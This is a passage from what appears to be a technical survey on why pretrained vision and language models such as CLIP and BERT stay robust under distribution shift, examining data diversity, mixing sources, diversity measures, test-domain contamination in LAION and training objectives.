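The collections are small compared with the 400 million pairs behind OpenAI's CLIP. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the trend for a given source does not depend on how much of it a model trains on. They note that CLIP models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer share a trend with OpenAI's models. This supports extending the single-source results to larger scales. It is weaker support for extending the mixture results, because a larger network trained for longer might keep what it learns from each source separate in a way that a small one can't.

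These results are consistent with those of Kempf and colleagues, where models trained on a mixture of styles did better on sketches than models trained mostly on photographs. Training on a mixture can easily make a model more robust than training on one of its sources, but the question here is whether it can make a model more robust than training on the best source alone.

### Why mixing dilutes the better source

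Nguyen and colleagues offer a small mathematical model in which dilution is unavoidable. There are two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and each example is

x = yθ + noise,

where the vector θ is the direction in which the two classes differ. Each source has its own θ. In one collection cats and dogs might differ mostly in the texture of their fur, and in another mostly in their outline. The simplest training method averages y·x over all the examples, which gives θ plus some leftover noise that shrinks as the number of examples grows. The resulting classifier checks which side of zero x falls on along that direction.

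The two test sets have directions of their own, θ_ID and θ_OOD. With many dimensions and many examples, the accuracies satisfy

Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) ≈ [cos(θ_OOD, θ) · ρ_OOD] / [cos(θ_ID, θ) · ρ_ID] · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID).

Φ⁻¹ is again the probit, and ρ measures a test set's signal relative to its noise. The cosines measure how well the training source's direction matches each test set's. The number of training examples cancels because it affects both accuracies equally, which is why all 30 million pairs gave the same trend as 15 million. Miller and colleagues' model required a classifier's direction to be independent of the shift, which put every classifier on one line. Here the training data determine the direction, so each source has its own line.

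Now mix two sources, A and B, with a share w from A. The average direction is wθ_A + (1 − w)θ_B. Its slope is proportional to

[w(θ_OOD·θ_A) + (1 − w)(θ_OOD·θ_B)] / [w(θ_ID·θ_A) + (1 − w)(θ_ID·θ_B)].

The numerator and denominator of the ratio are both weighted averages, so the ratio lies between the slopes of A and B as long as each source does better than chance on the ID test.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that sources A and B are equally large and equally noisy. In probit units, a model trained on A has an accuracy of 1.0 on photographs and 0.4 on sketches, and a model trained on B has 0.8 and 0.6. Doubling the number of training examples multiplies both of a model's scores by √2.

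| Training data | Slope | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.40 | 84% | 66% |
| B only | 0.75 | 79% | 73% |
| Half of A and half of B | 0.56 | 82% | 69% |
| All of A and all of B | 0.56 | 90% | 76% |

With the total amount of data fixed, a model trained on the mixture is less accurate on sketches than one trained on B alone. With all the data from both sources, it is more accurate on both tests than a model trained on either source, although the mixture's slope is still only 0.56. The mixture counts as diluted because dilution refers to effective robustness. For a model with 90% accuracy on photographs, B's line predicts 83% on sketches, and the mixture reaches 76%. Someone with both datasets and enough computing power may still get the most accurate model by using all the data.

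The theory shows a simple way dilution can happen, but it does not show that dilution must happen in real networks. A linear classifier has only one direction, so mixing two data sources has the same effect as averaging the models trained on each. A deep network could in principle learn separate features for sketches and photographs. The experiments with averaged predictions are better evidence than the theorem, and they suggest that CLIP did not gain anything this way when trained on 15 million pairs.

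Under the same theoretical model, discarding data can help. If an existing model is more robust than one trained on the full source, using the existing model to choose which examples to keep improves the slope. The makers of LAION similarly used an OpenAI CLIP model to discard poorly matched image-caption pairs. Nguyen and colleagues had not checked that this CLIP model met the condition, and they describe the theorem as only a partial justification.

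### Is a mixture better on average?

One argument for mixing sources is that nobody knows in advance which distribution shift a model will face. The best source for sketches is not the best for ObjectNet, so a model trained on a mixture could score below a different single-source model on each test and still have the best average.

Mixing sources is less likely to raise average robustness across shifts than it sounds, because the mixture's robustness interpolates between that of its sources. Suppose that source A gives 10 points of effective robustness on sketches and 2 on unusual viewpoints, while source B gives 3 and 8. If an equal mixture lands halfway between them on each shift, it gets 6.5 and 5. Its average is 5.75, compared with 6 for A and 5.5 for B. In general, a mixture that sits at the same fraction of the way between its sources on every shift can't have a higher average than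 the better source. In this example, mixing does improve the worst result, which is 5 for the mixture, 2 for A and 3 for B. The mixture could also have a higher average than either source if it landed closer to the better one on each shift. Nguyen and colleagues compare the trends one shift at a time, so their results don't show whether this happens.

A driving experiment shows a similar pattern. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained a controller for a simulated car on top of a frozen pretrained image network. They started with data from rural summer days, then added rural summer nights, then urban summer days. Success on rural summer days fell from 100% to 98.3% with the first addition and rose to 98.9% with the second.

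Twelve shifted settings have results for both controllers. When night driving was added, the success rate on the hardest of these, urban days, rose from 60.6% to 70.1%. But only five of the twelve improved, while seven got worse, and the average barely changed, from 90.5% to 90.1%.

Adding urban days to the training data raised the average from 90.8% to 93.8% on the twelve settings that allow a comparison with the original controller. All of the gain came from urban settings, which the controller had now been trained on, and the average on rural settings fell by about a point. These mixtures are only an analogy for pretraining because they combine task data, but they suggest that adding a source improves the average when it covers conditions that the old one covered poorly.

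The reply therefore gives a good reason to mix sources as insurance, but it does little to show that diversity causes robustness. If it did, a mixture should be more robust than its individual sources. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each candidate source separately on several shifts and then taking more data from the better ones, rather than sampling at random from everything to make the dataset diverse.

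### Four things that diversity can mean

So far in this section, diversity has meant the number of sources. In other studies, it can mean the number of classes, the variety within a class, or how widely a distribution spreads. A dataset can be diverse in one of these senses but not in another. For example, images collected from ten websites may all show the same products on white backgrounds.

Some kinds of diversity compete with each other. *On the Trade-off of Intra-/Inter-class Diversity for Supervised Pre-training* (2023) describes a pretraining set as K randomly chosen classes with n images each. The set has K × n images, so if that total is fixed, adding classes leaves fewer images to show the variety within each one. Calling such a set "more diverse" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies whether it has more classes or more images per class.

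Evidence about one kind of diversity does not necessarily apply to the others. Ramanujan and colleagues found that neither more classes nor more variety within classes changed robustness on iWildCam, but nearly all of those comparisons were within a single source, so they do not test the effect of mixing sources. Nguyen and colleagues mixed sources without controlling the range of objects or the variety within each kind of object, so their result does not show that either of these is useless.

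The training method may also matter. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) studied contrastive training on images alone, using sets of 100,000 ImageNet images drawn from different numbers of classes. The results suggest that some variety helps but that too much may weaken the features. One possible reason is that very different pictures are easy to tell apart, so the network doesn't need to learn fine detail. Replacing part of the pretraining data with images from another domain also lowered accuracy. These tests measured ordinary accuracy, so they are better evidence about feature quality than about robustness.

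### Measuring diversity

The claim that diversity helps would be easier to test with a numerical measure of diversity. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) introduced the measure that Sourget and colleagues applied to digits and X-rays. It is adapted from ecology, where researchers count the effective number of species in a population. A set of 50 blue diamonds and 50 yellow squares scores 2 if the two shapes count as completely dissimilar. A set of 90 diamonds and 10 squares scores only 1.38 because most of the shapes are diamonds. The score can express any of the four meanings above, depending on the measure of similarity, so researchers still have to choose which meaning they want to test.

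By this measure, adding a source can make a dataset less diverse. Friedman and Dieng prove a rule for combining groups that have nothing in common. For two sources in equal parts, it gives

V_mixture = 2√(V_A · V_B).

If source A has a diversity score of 100 and source B has a score of 10, an equal mixture of the two scores about 63. The mixture contains more kinds of data than A, but it scores lower because half of it comes from the narrower source. This happens whenever A's score is more than four times B's.

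Miranda, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced the diversity coefficient for text in *Beyond Scale*. They draw batches of text from a dataset and use the language model GPT-2 to describe each batch by which of the model's parameters matter most for predicting it. The coefficient is the average cosine distance between the descriptions of two batches. It is about 0.05 for text that is almost entirely one repeated token, and 0.40 for tokens picked completely at random.

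Here too, adding sources does not always raise the diversity score. Filtered web text from Common Crawl scored 0.250 on its own, while a blend of it with patents, medical abstracts, grant records and posts from a technology forum scored 0.217. One reason is that every batch contained the same blend, so the batches resembled each other. When Miranda and colleagues instead took each batch from a single source, the same five sources scored 0.294. Whether the mixture counts as more diverse than the web text therefore depends on whether the score is defined over mixed or single-source batches.

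They also trained language models on patents (coefficient 0.158), on medical abstracts (0.168) and on an equal mixture of both (0.195), with the same number of tokens each time. The mixture gave the lowest prediction error on two collections of general web text. The experiment did not compare this error to an ID baseline, so it does not test effective robustness, even though the result looks like the opposite of dilution. General web text also covers far more than patents or medicine, and a model trained on both is better prepared for it. Nor can a higher coefficient always mean better performance, because random tokens have the highest coefficient and a model can learn nothing useful from them.

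### Do the measures predict robustness?

The closest link between a diversity score and performance under shift comes from fine-tuning. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) generated a large pool of maths problems and another of sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence follows from the other. From these they drew about 300 training sets that differed in diversity. They measured diversity with G-Vendi, the Vendi score of the changes that each example would make to a small language model's parameters.

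With 100,000 examples per maths dataset, the rank correlation between G-Vendi and performance on unseen benchmarks was 0.90, compared with 0.75 for a Vendi score based on the meaning of the text. A varied set of 10,000 examples often beat a less varied set of 100,000 on the unseen benchmarks, while size mattered more on in-distribution tests. This is consistent with diversity contributing to robustness specifically, though Jung and colleagues did not calculate effective robustness.

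They also showed how much the kind of variety matters. They compared a training set that had many patterns of reasoning but few "personas", the fictional characters used to vary the topics and phrasing, with one that had many personas but few patterns of reasoning. With 10,000 examples, the model trained on the first set scored 54.8 on the unseen benchmarks, and the model trained on the second scored 38.2. G-Vendi correctly ranked the first set higher, but the score based on meaning ranked the second higher.

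*How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (Bilmes, Bhatt and Das, 2026) disputes that a higher Vendi score means better data. Earlier researchers had not built training sets to have the highest possible score, because the calculation was too slow. Bilmes and colleagues made it about 35,000 times faster and used it to pick subsets of ImageNet, each a tenth of the full dataset. They used the same gradient-based version of the score as Jung and colleagues. When they trained a network on each subset, accuracy rose with the score up to a point and then fell.

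A different measure, facility location, predicted accuracy much better. It is high when every image in the full dataset has a close match in the subset, so it rewards covering the original data, while the Vendi score also rewards including unusual images. But Bilmes and colleagues tested the networks trained on these subsets only on the standard ImageNet test set. Unusual images may do little for accuracy there and still be useful under a distribution shift. None of these studies relates the diversity score of a pretraining set to effective robustness, the measurement most needed to support or refute the diversity explanation.

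### Breadth as an adjustable number

Researchers can set the breadth of the pretraining data exactly when they use artificial tasks. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) uses this approach to study in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its input without changing its parameters.

In their main experiment, a task is a hidden vector θ. The model receives up to 64 pairs of a vector q and a number y = θ·q + noise, and must predict the next y. To do this well, it must in effect work out θ from the earlier pairs. During pretraining, θ comes from a Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a parameter ν that controls its tails. Far from the centre, the density falls off as 1/|θ|^(ν+1), so a small ν makes extreme tasks more common. The researchers compared ν = 3, 5, 10 and infinity, which is the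 ordinary Gaussian. They scaled every distribution to have the same variance, so only the shape differed. Then they tested the models on tasks centred progressively further from the pretraining tasks.

With an unlimited supply of pretraining tasks, the Gaussian distribution did best when the shift was small, and the heavy-tailed distributions did best when it was large. The same pattern appeared with a second family of distributions, and when the model predicted the next step of a quantity that fluctuates randomly but tends to return to its average.

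The advantage of heavy tails disappeared when the model trained on only a few tasks. A heavy tail consists of rare, extreme cases, and a small sample contains too few of them to learn from.

The accompanying theory separates these two effects. After T examples, the error in identifying a task θ* is at most roughly proportional to

ln(1/π(θ*)) / T,

where π(θ*) is how densely pretraining covered tasks like θ*. For a task far from the centre, this is about (ν + 1)·ln|θ*| / T. By this estimate, a model pretrained with ν = 10 needs 11/4, or nearly three times, as many examples in its input as one pretrained with ν = 3. A second bound covers the gap between performance on the pretraining tasks and performance on new tasks from the same distribution. It shrinks as the number of pretraining tasks grows, and it is worse for heavy tails.

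In this setting, a broader distribution does make the model more robust, but only with enough samples from it, so quantity and diversity are not competing explanations here. The test tasks are also extreme in the way that a heavy tail prepares a model for. There is no such guarantee that adding Flickr photographs to LAION would prepare a model for paintings. Azizian and Hasan worked only with numerical tasks, and how to measure the tails of a web crawl is an open question.

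## Whether pretrained models generalize or have seen the test domain

The web is full of drawings, so a model trained on web images has probably seen data like ImageNet-Sketch, although the explanations so far mostly assume that such test sets are unfamiliar to pretrained models. CLIP may do well on sketches simply because it trained on sketches, which would be ordinary in-distribution performance. This would explain why CLIP rises above the trend of ImageNet models, which have trained almost entirely on photographs.

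### Copies of test images and pictures in the same style

A pretraining set can overlap with a test set in two ways. In sample contamination, the pretraining set contains copies of the test images, perhaps slightly shifted or cropped. In domain contamination, it contains other images in the same style or domain. For example, a drawing of a teapot in the pretraining set trains the model on drawings, even if the test image is a sketch of a dog.

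Copies of test images in the training data are too rare to explain much of CLIP's robustness. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) searched a LAION collection of about 400 million image-text pairs for near duplicates of test images. It found them for 1,553 of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch (3.1%), 297 of the 30,000 in ImageNet-R and none in ObjectNet. Even if CLIP got every duplicated sketch right only because of the duplicates, they would raise its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by only about 3 points.

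Similar images that are not copies are much more common. The researchers measured the similarity of two images by the cosine between their CLIP vectors, which reflects both content and style. By this measure, 98% of the test sketches had a closer match in LAION than in ImageNet's training set, compared with 39% of the ImageNetV2 photographs. A CLIP model trained on LAION was also more accurate on sketches with closer matches there, correctly classifying 35% of those with no close counterpart and up to 69% of those with a near duplicate.

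This correlation could exist even if the similar training images did not help. A typical drawing of a common object is easy to recognize and is also likely to have close matches on the web. To find out whether the similar images helped, the researchers had to remove them and train again.

### Removing the closest images

Mayilvahanan and colleagues wanted a version of LAION that was no closer to the test images than ImageNet is. For each test image t, they found the similarity of its closest match in ImageNet's training set,

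g(t) = max s(t, x), where x runs over the ImageNet training images.

They call the full set of these values the similarity gap between ImageNet and the test set. They then deleted every LAION image x for which s(t, x) was greater than g(t) for at least one test image t. Suppose the ImageNet picture closest to a test sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.6 to that sketch. They would delete every LAION image with a similarity above 0.6 to the sketch, which probably removes many other sketches of violins but few sketches of teapots.

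The researchers started with LAION-200M, a version of the collection with most of its internal duplicates removed. They added ImageNet's training images, captioned with their class names, so that the pruned set would have exactly the same similarity gap as ImageNet. They trained a new CLIP model on each version. The table gives zero-shot accuracies in percent.

| Training set | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
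|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | None | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.90 | 43.99 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 | 44.12 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71 | 46.92 | 69.48 | 45.08 |
| Pruned for all six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 | 44.39 |

Removing the images closest to ImageNet-Sketch from the training data lowered accuracy on it by 5.4 points. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14% on sketches, so the pruned model still had about 31 points of effective robustness. Pruning for each of the four photograph test sets removed fewer than 400,000 images and changed accuracy on that test set by less than half a point. The researchers concluded that similarity to the test images is not the main cause of CLIP's robustness, and that this robustness must come from other properties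 of the data, such as scale and diversity.

One weakness of this argument is that the similarity gap controls only for the closest match. The pruned LAION set was no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet, but 8.9 million of its images still came within 10% of the cutoff for some test sketch, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet.

A more serious problem is that pruning removes pictures that resemble particular test images and leaves the rest of the domain in place. The researchers pointed out that sketches of other animals and objects remained in the training set. They did not try to remove all sketches because it was unclear whether to count borderline cases, such as tattoos or a small drawing on an object in a photograph.

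### Removing the whole domain

Several of the same researchers later attempted this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, using renditions in general instead of sketches alone. They sorted images by texture. Pictures that preserved fine natural texture counted as photographs, even if blurry or watermarked. Those with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches, paintings and cartoons, counted as renditions. Mixed cases, including tattoos on a clearly visible hand or back, counted as ambiguous.

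One of the researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, and the team trained classifiers on 13,000 of them. They used one classifier to find photographs and another to find renditions, both with a very high confidence threshold. On held-out images, 98% of those accepted belonged to the right category. The classifiers missed more than half of the photographs and renditions at this threshold, but losing a photograph harms the experiment less than letting in a sketch. The team used the classifiers to build two new datasets, LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions.

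The classifiers also showed that, after the earlier pruning, the set pruned for all six test sets still contained at least 11 million renditions, or about 22 million at the classifiers' normal thresholds. The earlier models had therefore been trained on many drawings and paintings.

The test sets needed cleaning too. In a sample of 1,000 images from DomainNet's paintings, 101 were photographs and another 104 were ambiguous. The researchers used the classifiers to remove such images, then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million images. The table shows average zero-shot accuracy on the cleaned test sets, in percent.

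| Training set | Five photographic tests | Seven rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural (photographs only) | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| The same, with 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 36.99 | 39.58 |

Replacing less than a quarter of the photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a point. The model trained only on photographs scored 21.98% on the original rendition tests, about 4 points higher than on the cleaned versions, because the originals contained stray photographs. Its effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R was much closer to that of ordinary ImageNet models.

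On most of the cleaned rendition tests, models trained on photographs alone had about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on equally large random samples of LAION, and this ratio stayed stable as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images. This is evidence against the idea that a sufficiently large and varied set of photographs teaches a model to recognize objects in any style. The photographs in LAION-Natural come from all over the web and surely show more kinds of objects and places than ImageNet does, but they did not make up for the lack of drawings.

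The researchers did not match the objects in LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition, so accuracy could have risen because the renditions showed more of the test classes, not because of their style. But then accuracy on photographs should have risen too, and it fell slightly.

The ambiguous images, which are part photograph and part drawing, may also matter. A model trained on the random sample of LAION did almost as well on renditions as one trained on the set with 13 million renditions, though the random sample contained only 4.5 to 8 million by the classifiers' estimates. The ambiguous images might account for this, but the researchers did not test their effect separately.

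### What exposure to renditions leaves unexplained

The model trained only on photographs had the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet as models trained on ordinary LAION data. Exposure to renditions therefore explains much of CLIP's robustness to renditions, but none of its robustness to shifts among photographs.

The deflationary account could still hold if web photographs already include the odd angles and untidy rooms of ObjectNet. The experiment can't rule this out, because its classifiers treat all photographs as one domain. Removing the 266,000 LAION images that were too similar to ObjectNet lowered accuracy on it only from 43.99% to 43.73%, which counts against a simple version of this explanation. But that removal would have left many other photographs taken from odd angles, just as pruning for sketches left other sketches. A better test would be to train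 a classifier to recognize unusual viewpoints and remove every photograph that has one. Some of the effective robustness on photographs may also come from using ImageNet as the only reference, as Shi and colleagues found for other CLIP models.

Photographs also help models recognize renditions when the training set contains both. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* reports an experiment that added increasing numbers of renditions to fixed sets of photographs. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Models therefore seem to learn something about objects from photographs that they can apply to renditions once they have seen enough renditions, rather than learning separately what each object looks like in each style. Per image, though, renditions improved accuracy on renditions much more than photographs did.

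When the total size was fixed, changing the proportions of the two datasets moved effective robustness between the levels each gave alone. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar dilution when they mixed web sources.

### Combining a known style with a known object

The results of the two LAION experiments are consistent if CLIP is capable of compositional generalization, which means recognizing a new combination of things it has seen separately. For example, a model that has seen photographs of dogs and sketches of cats might recognize a sketch of a dog. The models trained on pruned data could have done this because they still had millions of renditions of other things, whereas the model trained on LAION-Natural had almost no renditions to learn the style from.

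Kempf and colleagues tested this directly in their experiments varying the styles in CLIP's training data. They included sketches of certain classes in some training sets, then tested the model on sketches of classes it had seen only in other styles, such as photographs.

| Training set | Accuracy on sketches of the test classes |
|---|---|
| Mostly photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and four other styles, no added sketches | 30.1% |
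| The same, plus sketches of classes that are possible wrong answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of classes that are not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Upper bound, with sketches of the test classes themselves | 44.3% |

Adding sketches of some classes at first made the model slightly worse at recognizing sketches of others. The researchers suspected that, because every sketch in training showed one of a few classes, the model had learned that sketches always belong to those classes, and so might call a sketched dog a cat. They replaced these sketches with sketches of things that were not possible answers in the test, so this shortcut could no longer lead to a wrong answer. Accuracy rose to 36.9%, which closed about 70% of the gap between the accuracy with the photographic training set and the upper bound. The new sketches came from a different collection, which may also have contributed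 to the gain.

Kempf and colleagues suggest that compositional generalization could also be the main reason accuracy stayed high after LAION was pruned, though they can't exclude other causes. If so, CLIP needs training images of both the style and the object, but not always of the two together. It would then be doing more than recalling familiar images, but it wouldn't be generalizing to an unknown domain.

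Even this ability is unreliable. A model tested on quick doodles recognized 50.7% of those from classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% of those from other classes. The researchers suspected the captions, half of which mentioned the style. Removing the style from the captions made the final vectors of doodles and other pictures more similar, but accuracy on the unseen classes was still only 0.7%. The researchers then found that doodles shared fewer important neurons with other styles in the image network. The network may have learned to process doodles partly separately from other pictures, so its knowledge of photographs would help little with doodles of unseen classes.

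### Familiar data after fine-tuning

Most of the evidence above comes from zero-shot models. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) examined CLIP models fine-tuned on some domains and tested on another. For each test image, they found the most similar image in LAION-400M. The similarity between the two images predicted accuracy only weakly.

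How closely an image's vector matched the vector of its correct label before fine-tuning was a much better predictor of accuracy. Accuracy was almost zero for some of the worst-matched images and nearly perfect for the best-matched ones. The researchers call the well-matched images "in-pretraining" and the others "out-of-pretraining". Every fine-tuning method they tested did poorly on the out-of-pretraining images.

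These names are a little misleading because the score measures how well the pretrained model already connects an image with its label, not whether the pretraining data contained similar images. A model could connect them well because it generalized, or badly despite having seen many similar images with useless captions. The results suggest that fine-tuning rarely makes up for what a model failed to learn in pretraining, but they don't show whether what it did learn came from exposure or generalization.

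### Images that the web is unlikely to contain

Another way to avoid domain contamination is to test models on images so strange that their training data almost certainly contained nothing similar. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that older tests with blur, noise or compression no longer serve this purpose, since such images are easy to find in LAION. They created six unusual distortions, including one that rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of small, unrelated pictures, one that breaks it into bent vertical lines, and one that covers it with stickers.

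The researchers tested 58 vision models and 19 people on sorting images with six kinds of distortion into 16 broad classes. The best models were about as accurate as the best person on three of the distortions, including mosaics and vertical lines, and far more accurate on the other three. This is evidence against the strongest skeptical view, that models trained on web data handle only what they have already seen.

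Exposure to the distortions still made a large difference. A large CLIP network, pretrained on 2 billion LAION pairs and fine-tuned on ImageNet, scored 99.8% on undistorted photographs but 45.2% on mosaics and 24.6% on stickers. After further fine-tuning on the same distortions, it scored 80.6% on mosaics and 67.4% on stickers. The study also did not compare models that differ only in their pretraining data, so although it shows that some modern models cope with unfamiliar images, it does not show that web data is the reason.

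### Contamination in text

The same problem affects the evidence on language models, including RoBERTa's steady scores on ReCoRD's news articles. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, pretraining on news-like text instead of general web text raised the share of exactly correct answers on ReCoRD from 68.16% to 73.72%. This is a gain in ordinary accuracy, so it does not show how much of RoBERTa's robustness came from pretraining on news.

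Language contamination is a clearer counterpart to domain contamination. Models trained on supposedly English text often do surprisingly well in other languages. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) reports that common English corpora contain between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages. Non-English text made up only 0.78% of RoBERTa's training data.

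Blevins and Zettlemoyer then tested how well the models labeled parts of speech in about fifty languages. The rank correlation between accuracy in a language and the amount of that language in the pretraining text was about 0.6 to 0.7 for RoBERTa without fine-tuning and about 0.3 for BERT. A language's similarity to English was usually a weaker predictor, but this evidence is still only correlational. They suggest retraining the models on purely English text, but doubt that anyone could filter a web corpus well enough.

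*Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) proposed that documents containing more than one language help explain why PaLM, a large Google language model, can translate. Shao, Tang and colleagues tested the effect of such documents in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026). They trained models from scratch on 60 billion tokens of English and 60 billion of French, German or Spanish, with or without the roughly 2% of documents that contain both languages.

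| Training text | Average translation score (BLEU) |
|---|---|
| All documents | 22.3 |
| No bilingual documents | 9.8 |
| Only bilingual documents with parallel translations put back | 20.2 |
| Only bilingual documents that mix languages without translating put back | 12.4 |

Removing bilingual documents hurt translation much more than other abilities. Documents with parallel translations made up only about 0.3% of the text, but putting them back restored most of the lost BLEU score, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one. Without any bilingual documents, scores on cross-language question answering fell by about 10% on average, and scores on understanding and reasoning changed by at most 4%. The importance of exposure therefore depended on the task, just as it depended on the type of shift for images. The comparison with images is loose, because both languages stayed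 in the training data and the experiment mainly removed examples of translation.

Near duplicates are also harder to define in text, where two passages can pose the same problem in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for such semantic duplicates. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a programming benchmark. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found, so the usual checks for copied test questions detect little of this kind of overlap.

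They then fine-tuned the model on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves but did not rise on a related benchmark. Training on texts that were merely similar to the MuSR questions barely helped. The gain extended to the rest of the benchmark but apparently no further, as one would expect from domain contamination in text. The evidence that it stopped there is weak, because the model scored close to chance on the related benchmark both before and after fine-tuning. These results also come from fine-tuning rather than pretraining, although scores on unduplicated questions still rose by 10 to 11 points when duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, the rate the researchers estimated for real data.

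A closer text equivalent of LAION-Natural would be a corpus with all the news removed. One could pretrain one model on this corpus and another on an equally large corpus that includes news, fine-tune both on a task with no news in it, and compare their effective robustness on news articles. If the model pretrained without news did as well as the other, familiarity with news would not explain the robustness. It would again be hard to decide what to remove, since blogs, forums and encyclopedias often quote and paraphrase the news.

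## Whether the training method matters once the data are fixed

The explanations so far concern the data a model trains on, but the training method could matter too. BERT differs from GloVe in its objective (the quantity that training minimizes) and its architecture. It also passes a whole network to the task, while GloVe passes a table of word vectors. To test whether such differences make a model more robust, researchers have to change the method while keeping the data the same.

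### Learning without labels from the same images

The 2020 paper on BERT listed self-supervised training as one possible reason for its robustness. Hendrycks had tested the idea on images a year earlier. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 to do two things at once. The networks had to name the object in a picture and also work out whether the picture had turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The rotation task needs no human labels, because the training program does the rotating. The total loss was

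L = L_class + 0.5 · L_rotation.

Adding the rotation task raised accuracy on clean images only slightly, from 94.7% to 95.5%. On images with noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions, average accuracy rose from 72.3% to 76.9%, and with one kind of noise the gain was 11.6 points. A likely reason is that the rotation task forces the network to learn shapes, since a zebra's stripes are enough to identify it but don't show whether it is upside down.

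In another experiment, networks were pretrained on the rotation task without any outside data, then trained to classify using labels, some of which were wrong. Their average error on CIFAR-10 was 21.8%, compared with 27.4% for ordinary training.

These results show that the training objective can matter when the images stay the same. However, the corruptions are synthetic, so the gains may not carry over to natural shifts.

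Later comparisons used ImageNet and larger networks. *CNS-Bench* compares versions of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, on generated images with snow, fog, cartoon style and other disturbances. Its score is the rise in a model's error under these disturbances, divided by the rise for the older network AlexNet, so lower is better. Ordinary training on ImageNet's labels gave 0.926. Three methods that pretrain on the same images without labels and then fine-tune gave 0.636 (DINO), 0.669 (MoCo v3) and 0.732 (MAE). DINO and MoCo v3 also beat supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21k, which gave 0.722 with about ten times as many images.

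But the supervised baseline was weak. DeiT-3, a transformer of similar size trained on ImageNet labels with a more modern recipe, scored 0.610, better than DINO. Much of the apparent benefit of learning without labels may therefore come from comparing it with an old supervised recipe.

The same problem affects results on natural shifts. *MultiMAE* (2022) and *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), which introduced MAE, both report the accuracy of ViT-B models on the shifted ImageNet test sets. MAE trains a network to fill in hidden patches of an image. The table gives accuracies in percent, and the figures for the three self-supervised methods come from *MultiMAE*.

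| ViT-B model | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, baseline in *MultiMAE* | 24.2 | 43.5 | 31.4 |
| Supervised, baseline in the MAE paper | 27.2 | 49.4 | 35.6 |
| DINO | 35.5 | 48.1 | 35.4 |
| MoCo v3 | 33.2 | 48.4 | 35.6 |
| MAE | 35.1 | 49.3 | 35.5 |

All three self-supervised models are 4 to 6 points better on renditions and sketches than the supervised model in *MultiMAE*, but they have no advantage on either over the supervised model in the MAE paper.

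The gains on ImageNet-A are larger, but accuracy there rises by at least eight points for each point gained on ImageNet. *MultiMAE* reports ImageNet accuracy of 83.1% for DINO and 81.8% for the supervised model. At that rate, the 1.3-point difference would give DINO a lead of about 10 points on ImageNet-A, and its actual lead was 11.3.

The training objective seems to matter more for large networks. Moving from ViT-B to the larger ViT-H raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 48.3% to 64.4% with MAE, but only from 49.4% to 50.3% with supervised training. On ImageNet-Sketch, ViT-H reached 49.6% with MAE and 38.0% with supervised training. A large network may learn more from filling in missing patches than from predicting 1,000 class labels for the same pictures. These are raw accuracies, so part of the gain may reflect better classification overall rather than greater effective robustness.

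For networks of ordinary size, the results agree with those of Fang and colleagues, who found little or no effective robustness in contrastive models pretrained on ImageNet's images. A comparison on web images gives a similar result. Liu and colleagues trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million images and tested both on CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt test set. CLIP's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 82.8% and DINO's from 92.1% to 86.0%. The linear trend that Recht and colleagues found for these test sets predicts 80.6% for CLIP and 82.9% for DINO. CLIP is about 2 points above the line and DINO about 3, so learning from captions made little difference to robustness here.

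### Pretraining on the task's own text

The cleanest way to pretrain a language model without outside data is to use the task's own training text. Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) call this self-pretraining in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*. They pretrained a network from scratch on the text of a labelled dataset without using the labels, then fine-tuned it on the same text with the labels.

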